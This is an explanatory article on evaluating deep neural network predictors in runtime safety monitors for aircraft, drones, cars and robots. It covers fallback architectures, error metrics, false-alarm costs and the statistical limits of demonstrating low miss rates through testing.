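# How to assess deep neural network predictors in safety monitors

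## What a safety monitor predicts and why neural networks are used for it

A safety monitor observes a system while it runs and triggers a correction when harm is likely. The controller, which drives the system, may be a human pilot, a conventional control program or a learned one. The correction is usually a switch to a fallback, a simpler and trusted action or controller. A predictive monitor has to raise its alarm before the harm occurs, so it needs a predictor to estimate whether the system will reach an unsafe state within a set time. In many recent designs, the predictor is a deep neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that engineers fit to examples in advance.

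Predictive safety monitors existed before neural networks were used in them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one of them, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It contains no neural network. It projects the path that a recovery manoeuvre would follow, compares the path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer, and starts the manoeuvre when the two meet. The prediction relies only on flight mechanics and the map, and an engineer can check each separately.

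### From sensing to acting: a drone near a no-fly zone

*The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of such a monitor as a software design pattern, a reusable outline that programmers adapt to each application. The pattern is a network of small programs called agents. Source agents read sensors, and fusion agents combine the readings into an estimate of the system's present state. Prediction agents use that estimate to predict future states. A check-violation agent compares the predictions with a limit and outputs one of three signals: continue, get more data, or change course.

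The worked example is a simulated drone that should fly in a straight line over terrain divided into 20 by 24 tiles. Tiles more than two tiles away from the planned path form a no-fly zone. Wind and imprecise actuators push the drone off its path by random amounts. The drone finds its position by comparing photographs of the ground with stored images. This uses little energy, but clouds hide part of the terrain and the match is often poor. A GPS reading is far more precise but uses energy that the drone needs for other things.

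The monitor keeps a probability for every tile rather than settling on a single position. When a new photograph arrives, the fusion agent takes the previous probabilities, shifts them by the movement the controller has commanded since, and multiplies each by a measure of how well the photograph fits that tile. This update uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. To look ahead, the monitor shifts the probabilities again by the planned movement and the expected drift, and spreads a little of each tile's probability to neighbouring tiles because the wind is not fully predictable. It repeats this for each step up to a time horizon. If the predicted probability of entering the no-fly zone exceeds 5%, action is needed.

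In the run that Duracz and colleagues report, that probability is 0.1% at step 12. Wind moves the drone at step 13, and the probability rises to 1.9%, then to 2.0%, still under the threshold. At step 15 another gust raises it to 30.9%. The drone has energy to spare, so the monitor requests a GPS reading before ordering any manoeuvre. The reading gives a much more certain position, the probability drops to 1.9%, and the flight continues. Most of the 30.9% came from uncertainty about the drone's position. One step later the camera-based estimate is 27.5%, and a GPS reading raises it to 34.1%. The monitor orders a change of course, and the probability falls to 0.2% over the next three steps.

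The monitor could make two kinds of error here. If it had ordered a manoeuvre at step 15, the GPS reading suggests that this would have been a false alarm, an alarm in a safe situation. If it had raised no alarm at step 16 and the drone had flown into the zone, that would have been a miss, a hazardous situation without an alarm. False alarms can be harmful too, and Duracz and colleagues warn that needless corrections can destabilise a system that would otherwise have stayed safe and stable. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, an order that Hobbs and colleagues describe as critical to the system's acceptance. Acceptance matters because pilots can switch the system off. A recovery counted as free of nuisance only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The designers took this figure from test flights in which pilots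 dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable.

### Handing over to a fallback: the Simplex architecture

An alarm is useful only if something trustworthy can take over. The best-known arrangement for this is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, derives from a principle he calls "using simplicity to control complexity". His example is a programmer who has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one proved correct. The programmer can still use the fast program, provided it can rearrange the list but not alter the items. The programmer then checks that the output is in order, which is easy, and runs the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

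Control is harder than sorting because it is often impossible to check whether a command to a moving machine is the right one. Sha proposes a weaker check, which accepts a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller can still recover from the resulting state. He cites the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller is based on control laws from the 747 that had more than 25 years of service. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) repeats a comparison to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

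The timing of the switch therefore matters. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor that compares only the present distance with a limit would not detect the problem. The monitor has to switch before the system leaves the fallback's region of attraction, which is the set of states from which the fallback reliably brings the system back. Switching too early sacrifices performance. As Musau and colleagues point out, a rule that always selects the fallback is perfectly safe but loses the performance that the complex controller was meant to provide.

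Simplex divides a system into trusted and untrusted parts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the classical version, in which engineers certify the fallback and the decision module (the safety monitor) in advance and leave only the main controller unverified. A neural predictor puts a component that is hard to verify inside the monitor, which is supposed to compensate for the main controller's failures. If the predictor misses a hazard, the monitor won't switch to the fallback, even if the fallback is flawless.

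### Why explicit calculation is often too slow

The prediction itself has an exact definition. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, express it as time-bounded reachability: starting from the present state, can the system reach an unsafe state within a given time? Write $x$ for the present state, $D$ for the set of unsafe states, $T$ for the time bound, and $\rho$ for a trajectory, a possible course of the system over time. The ideal predictor is then

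$$F^*(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if there are a trajectory } \rho \text{ with } \rho(0)=x \text{ and a time } t\in[0,T] \text{ with } \rho(t)\in D,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A result of 1 triggers an alarm. One bad trajectory is enough, however unlikely, so this criterion is stricter than the drone's 5%. Other monitors estimate a probability, or predict whether the fallback will succeed rather than whether the controller will fail. The monitor in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does both. Cutting a walking robot's power makes it fall over, so the monitor estimates the probability that a stopping routine, started now, would bring the robot to a stable stance without a fall or a forbidden collision.

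$F^*$ is hard to compute. Many machines are hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with abrupt changes of mode. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) note in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* that reachability is undecidable for these systems outside some restrictive classes, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Practical tools therefore approximate, commonly by enclosing all the states the system could occupy in a simple shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and moving the shape forward in time. The true sets of reachable states are curved, so the simple shapes fit them loosely, and the overestimate accumulates with each step. Eventually the enclosure may touch the unsafe region even though the system never could, and the monitor raises a false alarm. Methods that keep the enclosure tight exist, but for nonlinear systems they are typically too demanding to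 run during operation, according to Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) likewise starts from the finding that the standard checking methods are impractical online for systems with random dynamics.

In timings by Bortolussi and colleagues, the reachability checker dReal averaged about 0.9 seconds per state when labeling 100 states of a cruise controller, and about 2.4 seconds per state for 100 states of a system of three water tanks. Across all their test systems, a trained network took between 1.4 and 31 milliseconds per state, including the time their method, neural predictive monitoring, takes to decide whether to rely on the prediction. A monitor that has to deliver a result many times a second can therefore use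 the network but not the checker.

Explicit calculation is sometimes feasible. Musau and colleagues ran a reachability algorithm in real time, with provable guarantees, on a one-tenth-scale model racing car by keeping the time horizon short and assuming that an opposing car holds its speed and direction. The F-16 system projects only a single manoeuvre. Jäger and colleagues do the heavy computation at design time and store the resulting safe regions, so their decision module needs 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Anyone assessing a neural predictor has good reason to find out whether one of these methods could have been used instead.

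The case for a neural network is strongest where other methods are impractical. Stored regions help little when the surroundings keep changing, because a robot that detects new obstacles faces a new reachability problem each time. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains networks offline on exact solutions because repeating the calculation for every new scene would take too much computation. A humanoid robot has too many joints and contacts for exact computation of any kind. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that uses signals from inside the modules of a self-driving car's software to predict whether the car will collide within the next few seconds. How these signals relate to safety is hard to work out by hand.

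### Training on labelled examples

Using a neural network allows the slow calculation to be done in advance, when its speed does not matter. Phan and colleagues sample thousands of states of a system and pass each one to an oracle, a procedure that determines its true label, which is 1 if an unsafe state is reachable within a set time and 0 if not. The oracle is a reachability checker or, when the system is deterministic, a plain simulator. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each value in one layer affects the values in the next, until the outputs are close to the labels. With 20,000 examples and three layers of ten artificial neurons each, training took between 2 and 19 seconds. Labeling takes much longer, since 20,000 labels would take roughly 5 to 13 hours at the checker's speeds reported above.

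The trained network returns a number between 0 and 1, and the engineer picks a threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Phan and colleagues consider misses the more serious error and tune their networks to reduce them. On six test systems, their best networks correctly classified 99.25% to 99.98% of fresh test states. Before any tuning, misses made up at most 0.33% of all states tested. Harder systems needed more data. For a helicopter model with 29 variables, increasing the number of examples from 20,000 to a million raised accuracy from 98.49% to 99.92% and cut misses from 0.84% to 0.04%.

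The choice of states to sample matters as much as the number sampled. Hazardous states are usually rare, so a uniform sample may contain too few for the network to learn the boundary of the hazardous region. Phan and colleagues start from unsafe states and simulate the system backwards, which yields as many hazardous examples as they want. Hazardous states are also scarce for the humanoid that Sun and colleagues study, and each label requires a complete simulated run of the stopping routine. Sun and colleagues train a first network, find the region where its errors concentrate, and run most of their further simulations there.

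The labels also limit how accurately the network can predict the real system's safety. An oracle works on a model of the system, so if the real machine has more friction or slower motors than the model, the labels are wrong about the machine, and so is a network that reproduces them perfectly. Explicit methods have the same limitation. Hobbs and colleagues state that safety guarantees derived from a model become invalid when reality departs from it significantly. Sun and colleagues reduce the mismatch by starting their simulations from states recorded on the real robot and randomly varying the simulated physics. A network adds another source of error, because its outputs can differ from the labels the oracle would have given to states that nobody sampled. Phan and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a network with guaranteed accuracy on such states.

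### A model open to inspection, and a network

The drone's predictor looks crude next to such a network, but an engineer can examine its parts separately. It assumes that a GPS reading is correct with a stated probability and otherwise falls on one of the eight neighbouring tiles, all equally likely. It also contains a rate at which wind spreads the drone's probable position, and a table of how likely a photograph taken over one tile is to match another. Each part describes one thing in the world and has an obvious test. For example, an engineer can check the GPS assumption by placing the receiver at known points and counting the errors.

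Such a check shows that some of the assumptions are weak. Duracz and colleagues filled the table of photograph matches by running the stored images through the matching program, but those images come from a photograph taken in good weather, while the simulated drone flies under cloud. The 5% threshold is also flawed, because the monitor compares it with the highest probability on any single forbidden tile instead of the total over all of them. Five forbidden tiles at 4% each would raise no alarm, although the drone would have a 20% chance of being in the zone. Both weaknesses are easy to find because the model is written down, and an engineer could repair either one without changing the rest.

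The parts of a network cannot be checked or corrected separately. Even in the networks that Phan and colleagues trained for their simplest systems, which have fewer than 300 weights and similar constants, no single weight stands for the wind or for the error of a sensor. Because the behaviour is spread over all the weights, changing one to remove a miss also changes the output for other states, perhaps for the worse. The formula for $F^*$ specifies what the whole network should compute, and an oracle can compare the two one state at a time, but nothing specifies what any layer or weight should contribute. Musau and colleagues name this difficulty of interpretation as the main reason for reservations about networks in safety-critical settings.

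In one experiment, Phan and colleagues let the constants of a nerve cell model vary by up to 50% in either direction and trained networks to cope with the variation. Accuracy was at least 99.7% with one or two constants varying. With three, it dropped to 97.9% and misses rose from 0.2% to 1.6%, probably because the space of possible inputs had grown and the number of examples had not. It took a test to reveal this drop, whereas in an explicit model each constant appears by name and a reader can see at once what happens when it changes.

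The two kinds of predictor can be combined. Derajić starts from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle, which needs no learning, and uses the network only to correct for the robot's dynamics. The correction can only make the estimate more cautious, so the predicted safe region excludes every detected obstacle however badly the network errs. The guarantee is limited because the monitor still relies on the network to predict whether the robot is already moving too fast to stop, which is the case where prediction is needed.

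Duracz and colleagues planned to try prediction agents "such as deep neural networks" in future work. They praised the predictive power of these models but conceded that their accuracy "can be hard to reason about". As a remedy, they pointed to research on network certification, which proves mathematically that a network's outputs have a stated property. Phan and colleagues had already noted that such proofs concern properties of a network's output rather than its accuracy, so a certified predictor may still miss hazards.

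## Stating how accurate the monitor has to be

The best networks that Phan and colleagues trained classified up to 99.98% of test states correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on how often hazards occur. Suppose that an alarm is correct for only 1 in 10,000 of a monitor's decisions. A monitor that never raises an alarm would then be 99.99% accurate but would miss every hazard.

A monitor might miss 1% of hazardous decisions and raise a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. Out of a million decisions, 100 are hazardous, and this monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 safe decisions, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. Its accuracy is 99%, lower than that of the monitor that does nothing. For this reason, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that accuracy can mislead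 when a dataset is unbalanced.

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, can also mislead when it is reported without the frequency of hazards. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that predicts collisions from the internal signals of self-driving software. When set to catch half of all collisions, it had a precision of 95% in simulated dangerous scenarios, where 50.4% of the samples were collisions. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 2.7%. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1 decision in 10,000 were hazardous, only about 1 alarm in 540 would be real.

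### Choosing what to count

A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% per decision means about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Getting down to one an hour would require a rate below 0.003% per decision. Consecutive decisions use nearly the same data, so the false alarms would probably come in bursts, and the claim has to make clear whether a burst counts once or many times. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a whole interval of unjustified alarm as one false alert.

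Misses should be counted per hazardous situation. If the predictor looks 3.6 seconds ahead, one approaching accident makes 36 consecutive decisions hazardous, and in the example this happens once every ten hours. A miss rate of 1% per decision could mean that the monitor misses a single decision in about a third of these situations, which is harmless if it raises the alarm at the next decision, a tenth of a second later. The same rate could also mean that it misses all 36 decisions in one situation out of a hundred, and each of those situations ends in an accident.

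The alarm must also leave the fallback enough time. If the fallback needs two seconds to bring the system to safety, an alarm raised 1.9 seconds before the harm predicts it correctly but has to count as a miss. The time the monitor takes to compute its prediction also reduces the time left for the fallback.

Published evaluations often measure earliness from some other moment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests monitors for robots whose controller is a large network that turns images and instructions into movements. It counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run of the task would have ended. On one set of tasks, its monitor gave early alarms in 48% of failing runs, compared with 39% for a version that did not keep learning. Some of these failures may already have been unavoidable when the alarm came. *ReAP* (2026) compares alarms with the moment when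 a failure begins. On one robot controller, the monitors with slightly higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on failed and successful runs) than its own raised their alarms, on average, after the failure had begun.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable miss rate

The required miss rate follows from the accident rate that the operator or regulator will tolerate. Write $\lambda_H$ for the number of hazardous situations the controller creates per hour, $m$ for the probability that such a situation brings no alarm in time, and $r$ for the probability that the fallback fails despite a timely alarm. The accident rate is then

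$$\lambda_A=\lambda_H\,[\,m+(1-m)\,r\,].$$

The expression in brackets is the share of hazardous situations that end in harm, and subtracting it from 1 gives the monitor's coverage. In the example, $\lambda_H$ is 0.1 per hour. If the tolerable rate is one accident in 100,000 hours and the fallback never fails, $m$ may be at most 0.0001, or one miss in 10,000 hazardous situations. A monitor that misses 1% of situations would result in an accident every 1,000 hours. A fallback that fails once in 20,000 attempts would account for half of the tolerable accident rate.

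A testable claim for this system could therefore be that, in the specified operating conditions and with this controller, the monitor gives at least two seconds' warning in all but 1 in 10,000 hazardous situations and raises at most one false alarm an hour.

The miss rate $m$ has to be the rate on the hazards that this particular controller creates. Multiplying a hazard rate from one test by a miss rate from another assumes that the two are independent, and they may not be, for instance if fog causes errors in both the controller and the monitor. A better controller lowers $\lambda_H$, which seems to relax the requirement on the monitor, but the remaining hazards may be the hardest to predict.

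### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Error rates treat all misses as equally bad and all false alarms as equally costly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that depend on consequences instead. Write $f$ for the component being monitored, $f^*$ for a perfect version of it, and $(f,m)$ for the component together with its monitor (here $m$ is the monitor itself). The safety return $R^S$ adds up a safety score over everything that follows a decision, and the mission return $R^M$ does the same for progress with the task. Averaging over the operating conditions gives

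$$SG=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)}-R^S_f\big],\qquad RH=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*}-R^S_{(f,m)}\big],\qquad AC=\mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f-R^M_{(f,m)}\big].$$

Safety gain ($SG$) is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard ($RH$) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost ($AC$) is the useful work lost. $SG$ and $RH$ add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

In the simplest case, every miss counts as one unit of lost safety and every false alarm as one unit of lost work. Safety gain is then the fraction of decisions in which the monitor detects a hazard, residual hazard is the fraction in which it misses one, and availability cost is the fraction in which it raises a false alarm. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use this version to assess monitors for a runway detector.

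The table applies the counts to the example, per million decisions. Its last three rows describe one network with three alarm thresholds. The network's scores for safe and hazardous decisions are assumed to form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for the middle threshold to give 1% misses and 1% false alarms. The area under the ROC curve is a common summary of how well such a network separates hazardous decisions from safe ones. It equals the probability that a random hazardous decision scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

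| Monitor | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarms | 99.990% | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| High threshold | 99.988% | 0.9995 | 82 | 18 | 100 | 3.6 |
| Middle threshold | 99.000% | 0.9995 | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 360 |
| Low threshold | 82.5% | 0.9995 | 99.99 | 0.01 | 175,000 | 6,300 |

Accuracy falls from row to row as the residual hazard shrinks, so the most accurate monitor here is also the most dangerous. The area under the curve is the same for all three thresholds because it describes how the scores are ranked, which does not depend on the threshold. It can help to compare networks, but it does not describe a monitor in use. If the network gets either all the decisions in a hazardous situation right or all of them wrong, only the low threshold meets the requirement of one miss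 in 10,000. That threshold sets off an alarm on more than one in six safe decisions, so the network would be unfit for this system even with a nearly perfect area under the curve.

The area can also be high for the wrong reason. In the robot trials of *RESCUE* (2026), all 262 failed runs reached the 220-step limit. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress had an area of 0.979, largely because failed runs were long. Correcting for length reduced the area to 0.637.

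### What false alarms cost

Engineers normally choose the threshold using validation data, which is kept separate from the training data, and the resulting error rates may not hold elsewhere. In *RESCUE*, a monitor whose threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% in the test. Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several high scores within a short period. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), on predicting failures of graphics processors in data centres, reports results without this rule. For one type of fault, the share of failures detected rose from 42% to 69%, but precision, calculated from the reported results, fell from about 61% to 29%. Waiting for repeated high scores also uses up warning time, which is acceptable in a data centre with a day's notice but may not be in a car with two seconds to brake.

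The most obvious harm from a false alarm is lost service, and the loss can be much larger than one would expect from the false alarm rate. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that should brake when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly. They ran the scene 53 times, with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor scored well on flagging detection errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then scored it by accidents and driving time. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident. It prevented half of these accidents but reduced the car's availability by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so late alarms did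 less harm than they would on a road.

False alarms can also create hazards. In a second experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone that has lost track of its position chooses an emergency landing zone from a photograph, and a monitor rejects zones that look dangerous. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. When the evaluation counted only how many unsafe zones the monitor rejected, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard was 0.195. When it scored the place where the drone finally landed, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. On some images the safety gain was negative because the monitor had rejected a good zone and left the drone with a worse one. Similarly, a false alarm could make a car brake hard on a motorway, where Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking may be unsafe. They add that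 handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed.

People also adapt to false alarms. At 360 an hour, an operator in the example would get about 3,600 between one hazardous situation and the next, and would have good reason to stop responding. If the operator ignores the alarms or switches the monitor off, the monitor's measured miss rate no longer matters.

### Weighing accuracy, warning time and computing cost together

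*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) compares four deep time-series networks, which predict a quantity's future values from its recent history. In the main case, a simulated aircraft uses a camera to taxi and has to stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline and 5 degrees of its direction. The monitor receives the aircraft's recent deviations, the recent outputs of the network that interprets the camera images, and conditions such as cloud cover. It predicts a probability distribution for the deviation at each of the next few seconds.

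The alarm threshold is a quantile of that distribution. At the 0.5 quantile, the monitor raises an alarm if the middle forecast crosses the limit at any step. At 0.995, a forecast probability of 0.5% is enough. For the best network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, moving from the first setting to the second had these average effects:

| Limit | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
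| Distance, 5 metres | 729 → 17 | 348 → 4,026 | 99% → 92% |
| Direction, 5 degrees | 867 → 154 | 345 → 4,809 | 80% → 31% |

Precision stayed higher for distance largely because violations were so common, occurring in 52% of the scenarios, against 22% for direction. If there were a hundred times as many safe moments and the error rates stayed the same, the 92% precision would drop to about 11%. Summary scores can also hide large differences in misses. At the 0.995 quantile, two of the networks scored 0.992 and 0.966 for distance on a combined measure that favours detection over precision, but the first missed 17 violations and the second missed 1,670.

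Sharifi and colleagues set the forecast horizon to three seconds, the minimum time a person needs to take over at 30 miles per hour. However, they count a detection as correct if the violation falls anywhere within those three seconds, so a warning only one second ahead counts as a success even though it leaves the person too little time to take over. In many runs, the aircraft settled on an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one and kept following it. Such a continuing violation is easy to forecast, so the low number of misses probably overstates how well the monitor warns of a first crossing.

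A horizon of 12 seconds would leave more time, but the best combined score at 12 seconds was lower than the best at three. DeepAR was the most accurate network at 12 seconds, but its computing time grows with the horizon because it forecasts one second at a time and builds each forecast on the previous one. It reached 10 milliseconds with 36 seconds of history and far exceeded that with 108 seconds, while the other three networks took about 2 milliseconds at every setting. Sharifi and colleagues use a practical limit of 10 milliseconds, the longest control cycle allowed in a race for driverless cars, and recommend the Temporal Fusion Transformer with the three-second horizon. They measured these times on a data-centre graphics processor, so an assessor would have to repeat the measurement on the aircraft's onboard computer. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports a median time of 2.18 milliseconds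 for its own monitor, measured on one processor core of a small embedded computer.

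## Estimating error rates from tests

A safety claim covers all the cases the monitor will meet in use, but a test only counts errors on a particular set of cases. In the example from the previous section, the monitor may miss at most 1 in 10,000 hazardous situations. If it detects all 1,000 hazardous situations in a test, its observed miss rate is zero, but a monitor that misses 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, would have a 37% chance of the same result.

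### The bound from a test without misses

Let $p$ be the true miss rate, and suppose that testers draw $n$ hazardous situations independently from the distribution that the monitor will meet in use. The monitor detects all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

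The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that a miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 hazardous situations without a miss. The robot trials of *RESCUE* contained 262 failed runs, so even if a monitor had caught all of them, the trials would have shown only that its miss rate was below 1.1%.

The 95% means only that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test without failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). It is not a 95% probability that this monitor is good enough, because that probability also depends on how plausible a good monitor was before the test. The difference matters for neural networks because they are easy to retrain. If a team trains 20 networks whose failure rates are all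 slightly above the bound and gives each a fresh test of 30,000 situations, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team also cannot add up evidence from successive networks, because retraining changes every weight, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software.

Good monitors can fail such a test too. One that misses 1 in 100,000 situations, ten times better than required, would still have a 26% chance of at least one miss in 30,000. Testers can allow one miss if they decide to beforehand, but they then need about 47,000 situations.

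In the example, a hazardous situation arises once every ten hours, so observing 30,000 of them takes 300,000 hours of operation. Testers who sample single decisions at random need about 300 million decisions, because only 1 in 10,000 is hazardous. Someone also has to label these decisions, which would take more than 83,000 hours at one second each.

If the 300 million decisions came from one continuous recording at ten decisions a second, the recording would last only 8,300 hours. It would contain about 30,000 hazardous decisions, in runs of 36 from only about 830 separate situations. Decisions within a run are far from independent, so a perfect score would support a miss rate of about 1 in 280 situations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses tests with this kind of dependence and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing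 than the same number of scattered failures.

### Failure rates too low to test

By the same arithmetic, testing cannot be the only evidence for systems with the strictest reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, a typical requirement for aircraft. This is about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

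Butler and Finelli also examined whether fixing faults during testing would help. They fitted a trend to the failure rates of a real program as its programmers removed one bug after another, and extended it to the required level. Reaching that level would have meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The trend is also a weak basis for trusting the final version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence that it has not is another long run without failure. The same applies to every round of retraining a network.

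*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for road vehicles, although their target is less extreme. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. More frequent harms take fewer miles to test for, and a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human injury rate. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but running a fleet of that size amounts to deploying the cars before the evidence has been collected.

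A different statistical method does not remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini started from complete ignorance of the failure rate and calculated what a run of $t_0$ hours without failure implies about the next $t$ hours:

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an assessor who started without strong beliefs about its reliability can give it an even chance of running another 1,000, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. To claim much more, the assessor has to start with strong beliefs. In one example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the testers have only a thousand hours, so the assessor practically has to believe the claim before the test begins.

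The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do. These results are often quoted as if they set a fixed limit, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny this in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*. Testing the example monitor is feasible. Its 300,000 hours would take one vehicle 34 years but 100 vehicles about four months. If the tolerable rate were one accident in a billion hours instead of one in 100,000, the same 100 vehicles would need more than 3,000 years.

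### Adding prior confidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before its final test, and they can use Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with the result. This normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify a prior in such detail, and the conclusion depends heavily on those details when failures are rare or absent. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less detail. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states the lowest failure rate that any such system could achieve and a confidence $\theta$ that this system's rate is no higher than an engineering target $\epsilon$. Among the prior distributions consistent with these statements, the method finds the one that least supports the claim being assessed and reports the confidence in the claim that this prior gives after the test.

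For a claim that the rate is at most $p$, with $p$ above $\epsilon$, and $n$ trials without failure, that confidence is

$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The formula describes the most sceptical assessor whose beliefs fit the statements. This assessor assumes that a good system only just meets the target and a bad system is only just too poor. These assumptions make a perfect score as unlikely as possible for a good system and as likely as possible for a bad one.

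Suppose an assessor of the example monitor is 90% confident that it misses at most 1 in 100,000 hazardous situations, and wants to be 95% confident that it meets the required 1 in 10,000. In a test of 8,300 situations, a monitor that misses 1 in 100,000 has a 92% chance of a perfect score, and one that misses 1 in 10,000 has a 44% chance. After a perfect score, the assessor's confidence is $0.9\times0.92/(0.9\times0.92+0.1\times0.44)$, which is 95%. The test needs far fewer than 30,000 situations because the odds were already 9 to 1 and only had to rise to 19 to 1.

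The table shows how the required number changes with the prior confidence and with a single miss. The calculations for one miss assume that every monitor of this kind misses at least 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence in 1 miss per 100,000 | Situations needed, no misses | Situations needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| None used (classical bound) | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 54,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 | 76,000 |
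| 10% | 57,000 | 98,000 |

Below a prior confidence of about 56%, the conservative method requires more testing than the classical bound. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. The required distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who was 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million for one who was 10% confident. A single miss cancels the reduction in testing even for the confident assessor, because a miss is much stronger evidence that a monitor is bad than a perfect score is that it is good.

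The method also relies on assumptions that testing cannot establish. It treats trials as independent, with a constant failure rate, so the network must stay fixed and the conditions stable. It cannot support a claim stricter than $\epsilon$. Most importantly, someone has to justify the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues had in mind vehicles whose safety subsystems are simple, contain no machine learning and can be verified conventionally. A monitor with a neural predictor is a safety subsystem that lacks these properties, so the strongest argument for high prior confidence does not apply to it.

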